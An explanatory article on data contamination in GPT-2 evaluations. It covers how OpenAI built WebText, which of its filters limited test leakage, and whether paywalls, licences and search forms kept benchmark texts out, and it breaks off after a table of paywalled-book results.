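# How the construction of WebText limits benchmark leakage in GPT-2 evaluations, and how to check for it

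## What benchmark leakage is and why it matters for GPT-2

Benchmark leakage, often called data contamination, is the presence of test material in a language model's training text. A test should show how a model handles new questions, but a leaked test may show only what the model has memorized. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam and whose examiner can't tell from the scores which one reasoned through every question and which one had seen the answer key beforehand.

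GPT-2 is a family of English language models that OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI trained it on WebText, a collection of some 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The company described how it built WebText but never released it, so anyone who tests GPT-2 has to work out indirectly whether the test, or something close to it, was on one of those pages.

### Language models and the tests people give them

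A language model assigns probabilities to text. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "floor" a probability of 0.2, "mat" 0.1 and "because" close to zero. The probability of a longer text x, made of pieces s₁ to sₙ, is the product of such next-piece probabilities:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

GPT-2 splits text into pieces called tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257. A common word like "dog" is usually a single token, while a rare one like "ombrometer" breaks into several.

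Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. No one has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. This first, general round of training is called pretraining, and the text is the pretraining corpus.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a word in its context, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the mean surprisal of a text in bits. If three words in a row have probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32, their surprisals are 1, 3 and 5 bits, the mean is 3, and the perplexity is 2³ = 8, the same as if each word had been one of eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in the 2019 paper *Language Models are Unsupervised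 Multitask Learners*. They reported perplexities of about 35 for the smallest version and 8.6 for the largest on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. "The cat sat on the mat" contains four 3-grams, starting with "the cat sat". Comparing texts by their n-grams doesn't require a model, whereas computing surprisal does. Two documents that share one 3-gram probably share it by accident, but if they share a run of thirty words, one of them almost certainly contains copied text.

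A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Researchers used to train a model further on a benchmark's practice items (fine-tuning) and then score it on held-out items. Radford and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, which makes the test "zero-shot". To get a summary, they gave GPT-2 a news article followed by "TL;DR:", which often introduces summaries on the web, and took the text it generated next. Without that hint, the score fell by 6.4 points. For a test that involves filling a gap with one of ten candidate words, they computed the probability of each candidate together with the rest of the sentence after it, and chose the candidate with the highest probability.

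Leakage is harder to control in zero-shot testing than in fine-tuning. An experimenter who fine-tunes a model chooses the training items and can keep the test items out. No one chose WebText's 8 million web pages one by one. OpenAI could drop whole classes of page, as it did with Wikipedia, but GPT-2's zero-shot scores still depend on the remaining pages, which could contain test items.

### Why people still study GPT-2

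Radford and colleagues trained four versions and used the name GPT-2 only for the largest. Today the name covers all four, and the model called "gpt2" on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, is the smallest. A score reported for "GPT-2" can therefore come from models that differ more than tenfold in size. The parameter counts also cause confusion, because OpenAI says in the notes to its public code repository, *gpt-2*, that the original figures resulted from an error, and it was using higher ones within six months of the first release.

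| Usual name | Parameters, 2019 paper | Parameters, corrected | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 117 million | 124 million | 12 |
| medium | 345 million | 355 million | 24 |
| large | 762 million | 774 million | 36 |
| XL | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | 48 |

People now use the GPT-2 models because they are small, free and familiar, not for what they can do. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the page for the smallest version, listed 10,125,941 downloads in one month, though automated scripts presumably account for much of that.

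One group of users works on interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) lists two circuits, groups of components that together do one job, that earlier researchers had mapped in GPT-2. One of them identifies the recipient in a sentence with two names, so that "After Ana and Tom left, Tom handed the keys to" continues with "Ana". In November 2026, He, Wu and colleagues returned to this task in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They took the 14 most influential attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) in GPT-2 small and measured all 16,384 combinations of them on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Testing every combination is only practical on a small model.

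Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have a different reason to use GPT-2. Their working theory is that words with higher surprisal take longer to read, and they need a language model to calculate surprisal. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models about the size of GPT-2 small fit human reading times best, and that larger models fit them worse even as their perplexity improves.

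Leakage can also distort results in this second field. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, compared ten models, three of them versions of GPT-2, with human reading times for 81,957 words. The texts included a complete Agatha Christie novel, Guardian articles and sentences from Wikipedia, and much of this material is on the open web. If a model's corpus included the novel, its surprisal on a given page may be lower than it would be for someone reading the book for the first time, which would skew the comparison with human readers. The risk also differs between models because, as Riccio and Maturo point out, OpenAI removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's corpus, while the other two model families in their study were trained on it.

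"GPT-2" sometimes means only the design, which other groups have trained on other text. The brain study *Neural tracking of surprisal in Spanish-English bilingual children* used a Spanish model of this design, and He and colleagues also tested five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differ from each other only in their random starting point. Facts about WebText apply only to the weights that OpenAI trained.

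### Four ways for a test to leak

Researchers have no agreed definition of leakage, as *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The four kinds here are close to lists that Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, and Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, have drawn up. An invented test item helps to keep them apart. Suppose a local newspaper printed this:

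"The bakery on Quay Street shut on 2 March, when a burst pipe flooded its cellar. Ida Falk reopened it a week later."

A benchmark author borrows the passage and adds a question: "Could a customer have bought bread there on 5 March?" The answer is no.

In the mildest case, the training corpus contains the newspaper page a test is based on, but none of the test's questions or answers. How much this raises the model's score depends on the kind of test. A reading test prints the passage above the question, so the model gains little from having seen it in training. Radford and colleagues found only a small benefit on CoQA, a set of questions and answers about documents, some of which were already in WebText. The benefit can be larger when a quiz gives only the question, because the newspaper page may then be the model's only source for the answer. If the researcher is measuring perplexity or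 surprisal on the passage itself, the whole test has leaked.

Keeping a benchmark secret does not protect against this. Angulo and colleagues suggest asking whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. For the newspaper page, it would not have, because the page was public before the benchmark existed.

Next, suppose a teacher's worksheet on the web reprints the passage and the question but leaves the answer blank. The model sees the wording but not whether the answer is yes or no. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, do not count this as contamination, except in perplexity tests, which have no separate answer to withhold. They class it with transductive learning, an accepted technique in which a model trains on test inputs without their labels. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data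 Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, do count it. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch with test texts mixed into the corpus, and scores rose, usually modestly. Adding the answers generally raised them more. It seems better to call this case contamination and judge separately how much the leak helped, because a definition that excludes it discourages people from looking for it.

If the worksheet has the answer filled in, a model that memorized the question and answer together can get the item right without understanding dates. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) ranks this as the most harmful kind of leakage and says it completely invalidates an experiment when the answers come from the benchmark's test portion. Leaked answers from the practice portion do less harm. Comparisons with other models that trained on the same portion are still valid, but the result no longer counts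 as zero-shot.

The pairing of question and answer matters more than the exact words. A separate answer sheet with the entry "17: no" would hardly help, since nothing ties it to the bakery. A reworded version, "Was the Quay Street bakery selling bread on the fifth? No", would help a good deal, but a search for shared n-grams would miss it because it has no two consecutive words in common with the original question.

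The last kind is later discussion of the benchmark, such as a blog post, review or forum thread. Xu and colleagues' examples of this kind include the distribution of the answers. If a post mentions that two thirds of the answers in the set are "no", a test-taker who leans towards "no" will get the bakery item right without reading it. A person could use that tip, but it is harder to see how GPT-2 would, because the remark would have to affect its response to a prompt that never names the benchmark. A post that quotes the item and explains the answer belongs with the filled-in worksheet instead.

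Xu and colleagues add that complete benchmark items with their answers do the most damage and are the easiest to find, while related text and stray information do less damage and are hard to trace.

The newspaper page that a benchmark draws on can be years older than the benchmark, but a worksheet or blog post about the benchmark can't be. WebText has no links from after December 2017, so for a benchmark released later, the main remaining risk is that WebText contains its source text. The questions could also be in WebText if the benchmark's makers took them from somewhere already public.

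### In the corpus, in the model, in the score

Even if the filled-in worksheet was among the 8 million pages, GPT-2 may not have memorized it. The page may have appeared only once in training and had no usable effect on the model. Or the model may be able to continue the passage word for word and still get the question wrong, because the test puts the question in a different form from the worksheet. The leak raises the score only if the model produces the memorized answer in response to the test's own prompt.

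Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured memorisation and exploitation separately. They used BERT, which fills in blanks in a text, whereas GPT-2 continues a text. They added half of a test set, with its answers, to the pretraining corpus and left out the other half. They defined memorisation as how much better the pretrained model guesses the answers for the included half than for the other half, and exploitation as the same gap in test scores after fine-tuning.

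Memorisation and exploitation did not always go together. In one run, with 100 copies of the leaked data in the corpus, memorisation reached 15% while exploitation stayed under 1%. When the leaked data came early in training, exploitation rose as high as 17% and exceeded the memorisation that Magar and Schwartz could measure. So a model can memorise answers without scoring higher, and it can also score higher from leaked answers that a direct memory test misses. These percentages should not be applied to GPT-2, because Magar and Schwartz cite work showing that fill-in-the-blank models memorise about ten times less than models that predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, and because real leaks rarely come in 100 copies.

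That leaves three questions about any test: whether it was in the corpus, whether the model memorised it, and whether the leak raised the score. The second and third need answering unless the test was definitely not in the corpus. The following sections take the questions in order, starting with how OpenAI built WebText, because its rules for choosing pages are the best evidence available to anyone who cannot search the corpus.

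## How WebText was built and what each step kept out

OpenAI built WebText by gathering links from Reddit, a discussion site where users post links and vote on them, then downloading the linked pages and discarding much of the downloaded material. Radford and colleagues describe the process in about half a page, and OpenAI never published the code, so outsiders have had to guess at some of the steps.

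### Why OpenAI started from Reddit

Common Crawl, a public archive of automatically collected web pages, would have been an easier source. It is many orders of magnitude larger than the datasets researchers had been using to train language models, but much of it is junk. Radford and colleagues found this in their own early experiments, and they cite Trinh and Le, who used Common Crawl in 2018 and complained of documents that were "mostly unintelligible".

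Trinh and Le got their best results by training on the small part of Common Crawl most similar to the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which a model must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Radford and colleagues decided against this approach because they didn't want to assume which tasks the model would face. Though they don't present it that way, the decision also helped limit leakage, because selecting the pages most similar to a test is likely to pick up copies of the test.

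OpenAI let Reddit's users choose the pages for WebText by keeping only links that had received at least 3 karma. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, explains in a footnote that other people had probably found these pages interesting, so their quality should be higher than Common Crawl's. Lists of test questions are dull reading, so they are probably rarer in WebText than in an indiscriminate crawl of the same size. But benchmark makers often take their source texts from news stories and popular books, which Reddit users like to share, so WebText may contain some of those texts.

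### The conditions for entry

A text is in WebText only if at least one web page that carried it met all of these conditions:

1. The text was online when OpenAI downloaded the page.
2. A Reddit user had linked to the page by the end of December 2017.
3. The link had received at least 3 karma.
4. OpenAI's software could reach the page.
5. The software could extract the text from it.
6. The page was not on Wikipedia.

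OpenAI also removed non-English pages, duplicates and whatever failed some unspecified cleaning rules.

To rule out a text, someone has to show that every online copy of it failed at least one of the conditions. This is much easier for a test set that exists only as a single compressed file on a university server, where one failed condition is enough, than for a famous poem that may be on thousands of pages.

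### From a link to a document

Karma is roughly a link's upvotes minus its downvotes. A new post starts with one point from its author, so two more upvotes were enough to reach the threshold of 3. The threshold kept out links that nobody noticed and links that readers voted down, which must have included a lot of spam. It was less effective at keeping out benchmarks, because a researcher who announced a new dataset in a machine learning forum could easily get two upvotes.

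OpenAI downloaded the pages that Reddit posts linked to, and Radford and colleagues don't mention following links any further. This probably kept out more test items, because a post about a dataset usually links to its home page or a paper, and the items are another click or two away. OpenAI also took only outbound links, meaning links from Reddit to other sites, so a riddle or grammar puzzle that someone typed into a Reddit post is not in WebText unless another site reprinted it.

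Pages also had to be reachable on the day of the download, and OpenAI has not given that date. Pages deleted before then are missing from WebText, even if archived copies still exist. Paywalls and login forms raise a similar problem, which the next section covers.

OpenAI used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to extract the main text of web pages from their HTML, which also contains menus, adverts and scripts. PDFs, spreadsheets and zip archives presumably contributed nothing, because the programs worked on HTML. This matters because benchmark makers usually distribute their items as data files and print examples in PDF papers. Examples on an ordinary web page could still get through, as could a data file that a site such as GitHub displays inside a web page. Reader comments were less likely to get through, because extraction programs try to separate the article from everything around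 it.

One count suggests that processed benchmark files rarely got into WebText. Several older language-modelling benchmarks replace rare words with the placeholder `<UNK>`, for "unknown". Radford and colleagues found it only 26 times in WebText's 40 billion bytes, whereas one copy of such a file could contain it thousands of times. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the placeholder looks like an HTML tag and the extraction programs may have deleted it.

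De-duplication removes repeated pages. One copy of a leaked text still remains, but there is less of the repetition that helps a model memorise it. The language filter is easier to judge, because Radford and colleagues ran a language detector over WebText and found 10 MB of French, about one part in 4,000. Their examples are French phrases inside English pages, such as a politician's quoted remark with a translation. WebText is therefore very unlikely to contain a whole French test set, but it could well contain an English page that discusses a few French example sentences.

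After these steps, OpenAI had slightly over 8 million documents totaling 40 GB of text, or about 5,000 bytes (roughly 840 English words) per document.

The ratio of those 8 million documents to the 45 million links that Radford and colleagues started from, less than one in five, is a poor guide to the chance that a particular text got in. Many links must have led to pictures and videos. When several links led to copies of one article, only one of them added a document, although the article is in the corpus. The two figures may also cover different periods, because Radford and colleagues give the 45 million for WebText in general and the 8 million for a "preliminary version" that stops at December 2017, which is the version they used for GPT-2.

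### What the cutoff date proves

The December 2017 cutoff applies to the links. It does not directly limit the age of the text on the pages, which may have changed between the day someone posted the link and the day OpenAI followed it. A project page on GitHub or the front page of a blog keeps its address while its contents change. This gives three periods for the date on which a text first went online:

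| Text first online | Could it be in WebText? |
|---|---|
| By the end of December 2017 | Yes, if a page with the text met the other conditions |
| January 2018 to 14 February 2019 | Only if someone added it to a page that already had a qualifying link, before OpenAI's download |
| After 14 February 2019 | No, because OpenAI had announced the trained models by then |

The middle case is a narrow gap, and in practice people treat anything written after 2017 as absent from WebText. Radford and colleagues do the same, stating that WebText contains no questions or answers from CoQA, a set of questions about documents, because CoQA came out after the cutoff. The assumption is reasonable for a benchmark written entirely from scratch in 2018. If a result depends on this assumption, a benchmark from after February 2019 is safer.

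The dates of a benchmark's source texts need to be checked separately from the date of the benchmark itself. Radford and colleagues found about 15% of CoQA's news documents in WebText. WebText also contained Rudyard Kipling's *The Jungle Book*, from 1894, which is in the test portion of the Children's Book Test, a benchmark in which the model fills gaps in passages from children's books. Radford and colleagues therefore reported their score on the validation portion, where they found no significant overlap.

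A source text can be old enough for WebText and still not be in it. The newspaper story about the flooded bakery cellar in the previous section could date from 2012, well before the cutoff, but it would be included only if a Reddit user had linked to it and at least two others had upvoted the link. A story about a local bakery is far less likely to meet that condition than a national newspaper's report on an election.

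The wording of the items can also be much older than the benchmark. Some benchmark makers collect old exam questions, or example sentences that linguists have reused for decades. The cutoff doesn't keep exam questions from 2014 out of WebText, even if the benchmark that uses them was published in 2020.

People can also apply the wrong cutoff by confusing WebText with WebText2, a larger corpus that OpenAI made later and did not use for GPT-2. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes WebText2, which added links from January to October 2018 and came to 20.3 million documents and 96 GB. All of Reddit's earlier history had yielded 8 million documents, so ten months of links can hardly explain 12 million more. OpenAI probably also kept more of the older material, so finding a pre-2018 page in WebText2 would not show that the page was in GPT-2's corpus.

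### What removing Wikipedia did

Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia documents because many other datasets draw on Wikipedia, and overlap between training and test data would have complicated their analysis. *WebText Background*, from the later public imitation OpenWebText2, gives a different reason, that OpenAI already had a separate Wikipedia dataset. OpenAI's own explanation deserves more weight, and it makes this the only step OpenAI is on record as taking to limit leakage. The other steps had different purposes and limited leakage only incidentally.

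Excluding Wikipedia from WebText probably removed a lot of text. Wikipedia is among the best-represented sites in C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

OpenAI removed Wikipedia pages from WebText, but there is no sign that it searched other sites for Wikipedia's sentences. Hugging Face therefore goes too far when it tells users on its GPT-2 page that "the model was not trained on any part of Wikipedia", a sentence that Azure AI, Microsoft's platform for AI models, repeats. Journalists and bloggers quote Wikipedia, and some websites copy whole articles. The Internet Archive (archive.org), one of the sites that Reddit users linked to most, stores old versions of web pages, including Wikipedia's. If OpenAI recognised Wikipedia pages by their web address, which it has not said, it would have missed archived copies.

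Text has also been copied into Wikipedia. Its editors have used passages from out-of-copyright encyclopedias, and the originals are on other sites. Radford and colleagues don't say whether "Wikipedia documents" included pages from sister projects such as Wikisource, a library of old books and documents. Their counts, which a later section covers, show that some word sequences from Wikipedia-based test sets occur in WebText.

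How well removing Wikipedia protects against leakage depends on the test. It helps a lot when a researcher measures perplexity on complete Wikipedia articles, because few articles have a complete copy elsewhere that someone also posted to Reddit. It helps less when the test consists of single sentences, since one quotation in a blog post is enough to leak an item. It helps even less with factual questions. When Radford and colleagues asked GPT-2 who wrote the book on the origin of species, it answered "Charles Darwin" with a probability of 83.4%, but many pages outside Wikipedia contain that fact.

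### What the list of domains can show

OpenAI published the names of the 1,000 most frequent domains in WebText and described the list in its *GPT-2 model card* (2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the top twenty. Google is first, followed by Archive.org, Blogspot, GitHub and *The New York Times*. At least seven of the twenty are news organisations. The list also includes IMDb and the US National Institutes of Health, and benchmark makers have taken material from both.

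The numbers that go with the names are harder to interpret. *What's in my AI?* (Thompson, 2022) reproduces them for the top 50 domains, from 1.54 million for Google down to about 60,000 for Buzzfeed. They total 9.3 million, more than the number of documents in the whole corpus, so they can't be counts of the final documents. Thompson treats them as counts of links, but they aren't raw counts of Reddit links either, because Wikipedia and YouTube are missing from the top 50 and Reddit users link to both often. OpenAI seems to have counted after dropping some sites and before it finished removing duplicates and failed pages.

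Thompson also converts the link counts into tokens per domain, but those figures are too high because he assumed that WebText2 was only about 25% larger than WebText. That gave him 15 billion tokens for WebText. By OpenAI's figures, WebText2 averages 4.2 bytes per token, and at that rate WebText's 40 GB is about 9.5 billion tokens.

Within these limits, the list is useful for judging source texts. Suppose a newspaper has two million articles online and the list gives it 250,000 links, about as many as *The Guardian* has. If every link led to a different article, WebText could contain at most one in eight of the articles from the newspaper's own site. A benchmark of 1,000 articles chosen at random from that newspaper would then have at most about 125 in WebText. The number could be higher if the benchmark favored widely read articles, because people are more likely to post those to Reddit.

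The list is much less useful for showing that a site is absent. The top 50 domains account for only about a fifth of the 45 million links, so many pages came from small sites. One qualifying link is enough to bring in a test set, and a site with one link would not appear among the top 1,000.

### What OpenAI left unsaid

OpenAI has not disclosed how it de-duplicated WebText. Radford and colleagues write only that they used de-duplication and "some heuristic based cleaning". Two students at Brown University had to invent their own rules when they built OpenWebText, the public imitation of WebText. They broke each page into runs of five words and removed pages whose similarity on that measure was above 0.5, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021). Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that they tried several times to contact GPT-2's authors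 about the model and its evaluation, without success.

A rule like that catches a news agency story that two papers printed with small changes, but not a passage quoted in a longer article. A 60-word benchmark passage contains 56 runs of five words, and a 1,000-word article that quotes it contains 996. Even if another page consists of only the passage, the two pages share only about 6% of their runs, so both stay. OpenAI's method may have been looser still. Radford and colleagues recommend "fuzzy matching", which finds near-copies, as a better technique for future work, and this suggests that they had not used it. If they removed only exact copies, a widely reprinted passage could occur in WebText many times.

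OpenAI also kept its cleaning rules secret, but it later released some WebText documents. Gokaslan and colleagues found that about 260,000 of these ranged from 40 to 1,024 tokens. The 40-token minimum may well be one of the cleaning rules. If so, the bakery passage, at 23 words, would have been too short to be included as a page of its own.

The 1,024-token limit on document length probably applies only to the released sample. At 4.2 bytes per token, the average WebText document has nearly 1,200 tokens, which is over that limit. OpenAI probably cut the sample's documents at 1,024 tokens, which is also the most text GPT-2 can process at once. A passage deep inside a long page could therefore still have been in the training data.

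The 250,000 main documents in OpenAI's release come from the WebText test set, according to OpenAI's notes accompanying the files. This appears to be the portion, about 5% of the corpus, that Radford and colleagues held back from training to check the models' predictions. The documents are therefore not a sample of what GPT-2 learned from, although OpenAI's announcement called them part of the corpus "used to train GPT-2". Finding a benchmark item in these files shows that pages of that kind could pass OpenAI's filters. The models did not train on that copy, though they may have trained on another. A search that finds nothing has covered only about 3% of WebText.

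It is unclear whether WebText includes links from Reddit comments or only links submitted as posts. OpenAI wrote that it took "all outbound links" with at least 3 karma, which could mean either. If it included comment links, the comment's karma would presumably count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* repeats the wording without clarifying it. OpenWebText and OpenWebText2 both used only links from posts.

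The difference could be large for benchmarks, because people often answer a question in a comment by linking to an obscure page, such as a linguistics handout or a list of logic puzzles, that few people would submit as a post. Searching Reddit's posts for links to such a page is still useful, since a qualifying post from before 2018 is good evidence that the page could have entered WebText. Even if the search finds no post, the page may have come in through a comment.

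## Whether paywalls, licences and search forms kept test sets out

A Reddit link could bring a page's text into WebText only if OpenAI's scraper could read the page. Researchers often infer that a test set made from subscription newspapers, a licensed corpus or a searchable database can't have leaked. Such test sets often didn't leak, but restricted access is seldom the only reason, and OpenAI never claimed to have kept such text out.

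### OpenAI described no paywall filter

Radford and colleagues don't mention paywalls in their account of how they cleaned WebText, nor does OpenAI in its model card or public code repository. Hugging Face tells users that the corpus contains "a lot of unfiltered content from the internet". If paywalled text is missing from WebText, that is a side effect of how OpenAI collected pages. Its software presumably visited newspaper sites without a subscription, and some didn't send it the article.

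OpenAI did not avoid newspapers with paywalls either. *The New York Times* has had a paywall since 2011, and it has 333,160 entries in OpenAI's list of domains, according to the *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) in its copyright suit against OpenAI. A defence brief in the case, reprinted in HackerNoon's *ChatGPT's predecessor could translate French*, describes Times content as a tiny fraction of WebText but acknowledges that the newspaper was among the top 15 domains. Both descriptions fit the number, since the Times would account for about 4% of the corpus if every entry had become a document. *The Seattle Times*, which also has a paywall, ranks 221st according to *Seattle Times v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint it filed jointly with *Newsday*.

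Ziff Davis found that nearly 10% of the web addresses in a public imitation of WebText came from 15 "premium" publishers, as reported in Axios' *Ziff Davis study says AI firms rely on publisher data* (2024). Ziff Davis is a publisher with an interest in the result, and not all premium publishers charge readers.

These figures count links and addresses, so they don't show how much of each article the scraper captured. A page that yielded a headline and two free sentences counts the same as a complete article. A researcher can check this more directly by searching the 250,000 held-out documents that OpenAI released for a sentence from near the end of an old article in a subscription newspaper. A match in a document that is plainly the newspaper's own page would mean the scraper got past the free opening at least once.

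### What the paywall argument assumes

To conclude that a text behind a barrier was not in WebText, a researcher has to assume all of the following:

1. The publisher showed the text only to people who had paid, registered or filled in a form.
2. OpenAI's scraper could not get past the barrier.
3. No one had put a copy anywhere else that the scraper could reach.

If one of these assumptions is false and a page containing the text met the other conditions for inclusion, the text could have entered WebText.

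Many newspapers with paywalls let everyone read the start of an article. If the local newspaper in the earlier example had a paywall that began after the first 50 words, the whole 23-word passage about the bakery on Quay Street would still be free. Benchmark makers often want short passages that make sense alone, and the opening of a news story is a convenient place to find one. Publishers also make some articles free in full, as the Japanese business newspaper *Nikkei* sometimes does when the topic is important enough.

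Paywalls also change over time. In January 2019, *Newsday* introduced a metered paywall, which gives each visitor some free articles before asking for money. It replaced this with a full paywall in August 2022. The paywall on the site today therefore doesn't show what OpenAI's scraper could have read there in 2018.

A scraper can get past some paywalls without a subscription. A metered paywall has to recognise returning visitors, and newspapers have usually done this with cookies, small files that a site stores in the visitor's browser. A scraper that doesn't keep cookies looks like a new visitor each time and can go on receiving free articles. Some other paywalls send the full article to the browser and then cover it with a script, so a program that reads the page's HTML still gets the article.

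The Seattle Times alleges in a lawsuit that Common Crawl's crawler takes in a substantial amount of paywalled text because it saves the full HTML of each page. OpenAI used a different crawler, but it also extracted its text from HTML, so the same kind of paywall could have failed in the same way. Whether it did would depend on how each newspaper had set up its site on the day of the download, which no one outside OpenAI knows.

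The hardest assumption to defend is that no one had put a copy elsewhere, since it covers the whole web and not just one site. Reddit users who run into a paywall often look for a saved copy on an archive site, and Archive.org is second in OpenAI's list of WebText domains. Blogs also quote newspaper articles, usually a paragraph or two. Copies that Reddit users paste into comments matter less, because OpenAI collected only pages on other sites that Reddit linked to.

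Linguists often print their test sentences in a paper's appendix, and a journal may charge for the paper while the author offers a free copy on a personal website. Most of these copies are PDFs, which probably didn't get into WebText. Test sentences are more likely to have got in through PubMed Central, a free library run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has web versions of many papers that journals sell. The NIH's domain is among the top twenty in WebText.

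### The Penn Treebank: a licensed corpus

The Penn Treebank is a collection of English sentences that linguists at the University of Pennsylvania annotated with their grammatical structure. Researchers also measure perplexity on the plain text of one part, which consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989 (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*). The Linguistic Data Consortium distributes the corpus under a licence, and the *Journal* has charged for its website since the 1990s, so the text would seem doubly protected.

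The Treebank's licence forbids buyers from passing on the files, but copies are already public. NLTK, a free toolkit for processing language, includes a sample of the Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* articles. GitHub also hosts the processed version that language modellers use, which anyone can read in a browser. Tutorials and lecture notes often quote the collection's opening sentence, about 61-year-old Pierre Vinken joining a company's board.

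Magnusson and colleagues point out that the processed version is already split into tokens and has a placeholder in place of uncommon words. In that version, the famous sentence has no capital letters and is missing both "Vinken" and "61". A tutorial that quotes the original is therefore not an exact copy of the benchmark, but training on it would still help a model predict the rest of the sentence.

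Radford and colleagues found only 0.88% of the Treebank test set's eight-word sequences in WebText. The age of the articles probably explains this better than the licence does. They appeared before newspapers had websites, and hardly anyone on Reddit would have had a reason to post a market report from 1989. English Gigaword, another licensed corpus from the same distributor, contains stories from news agencies such as the Associated Press. Newspapers across the United States put the same stories on their own websites, often for free, so Gigaword's licence gives almost no protection to a test built from it.

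### The Dundee corpus: text that is not online

Psycholinguists use the Dundee corpus to study eye movements in reading. Its English texts are 67 editorials from *The Independent*, a British newspaper. Of the five English reading corpora examined in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025), Dundee is the only one whose source text is mostly not available online. Another of the five, GECO, uses an Agatha Christie novel that anyone can download from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books.

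A test set's absence from the web is much better evidence that it stayed out of WebText than a paywall is, because the scraper had nothing to fetch. Oh and colleagues searched OpenWebText and found only partial overlaps with the editorials.

The argument still has two gaps. "Mostly not online" means that a few of the editorials may be online. The argument also depends on whether the text was online in 2018, which a search today can't fully establish, since newspapers add old articles to their sites and delete others. Searching for a distinctive sentence from each of the 67 editorials, including on archive sites, would take an afternoon and narrow both gaps.

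### DreamBank: reports behind a search form

DreamBank is an online collection of dream reports, about 22,000 of them in English, that people and research projects have gathered over decades. Anyone can read the reports for free, but only after filling in a form.

Bertolini, Consoli and Weeds (*Dreams are more “predictable” than you think*, 2025) used DreamBank to test the belief that dreams are too strange for models trained on web text. They compared about 13,000 dream reports with a similar number of Wikipedia passages. Taken one at a time, the dream reports had lower perplexity than the Wikipedia passages for all four GPT-2 models. If WebText included DreamBank, that could explain the result, particularly as OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from WebText.

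Bertolini and colleagues found one link from Reddit to DreamBank, and it led to the main page, which has no dream reports on it. To see any, a visitor has to choose settings, such as the collection or the length of the reports, and then request a sample. There is no sign that OpenAI's scraper filled in forms, so it would have collected at most the text of the main page. Bertolini and colleagues conclude that a leak of any consistent part of their test data is "quite unlikely".

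An argument that a test set stayed out of WebText is stronger if it starts from the Reddit links than if it relies only on a paywall or search form. A search form alone would not have been enough, because many forms put the visitor's choices into the web address of the results page, and a Reddit user can post that address like any other. A researcher who wants to rely on a form should submit it once and check whether the results page has its own address.

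Search forms don't stop people from making copies, either. Bertolini and colleagues mention that programmers have written code that repeatedly requests samples from DreamBank until it has collected the reports. Anyone who runs such a program can post the resulting file on GitHub. To rule out such copies, a researcher would have to search for sentences from the reports as well as links to DreamBank. WebText may also have included links from Reddit comments, which are harder to search than posts.

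The results give some independent evidence against leakage. Larger models generally memorise more, so a leak should have increased the advantage of the dream reports as the models grew. Instead the difference between the two sets of texts shrank steadily, from 0.34 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.15 for the largest on the statistic that Bertolini and colleagues used. This is only a hint, because larger models may simply be better at formal prose.

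Evidence that few test items leaked may be enough to trust a result for the whole test set but not for a small subgroup. If 20 dream reports had been quoted on web pages that made it into WebText, they would be about 0.15% of the 13,000 reports in the main test, too few to affect the average. But Bertolini and colleagues also looked at smaller groups, including 285 reports from blind dreamers and about 70 from a Vietnam veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder. If the 20 leaked reports all came from the veteran, they would be more than a quarter of that group.

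### Later tests of paywalled text

Two later studies tested models directly on text from behind a paywall. They help show how such text can reach a model and what traces it leaves, though neither is about WebText or OpenAI's GPT-2 models.

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, asked whether three later OpenAI models had trained on books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books. They divided 34 books into 13,962 paragraphs. The publisher lets anyone read the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four, and charges for the rest, so every book has both free and paid text.

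Rosenblat and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice quiz in which it had to pick a real paragraph from a book over three paraphrases written by another AI model. They repeated each question with the four options in all 24 possible orders and averaged the results for each book. Capable models can often tell human writing from a paraphrase, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model trained on a book. GPT-4o picked the right paragraph 78% of the time even for books that came out after its training data ended. The researchers therefore compared older books, which the model could have seen, with newer ones. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. A value of 0.5 means that the scores don't separate the two groups.

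| Model | Paid text (95% interval) | Free text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 (0.60–0.96) | 0.64 (0.36–0.93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 (0.28–0.83) | 0.55 (0.20–0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 (0.28–0.77) | 0.64 (0.39–0.86) |

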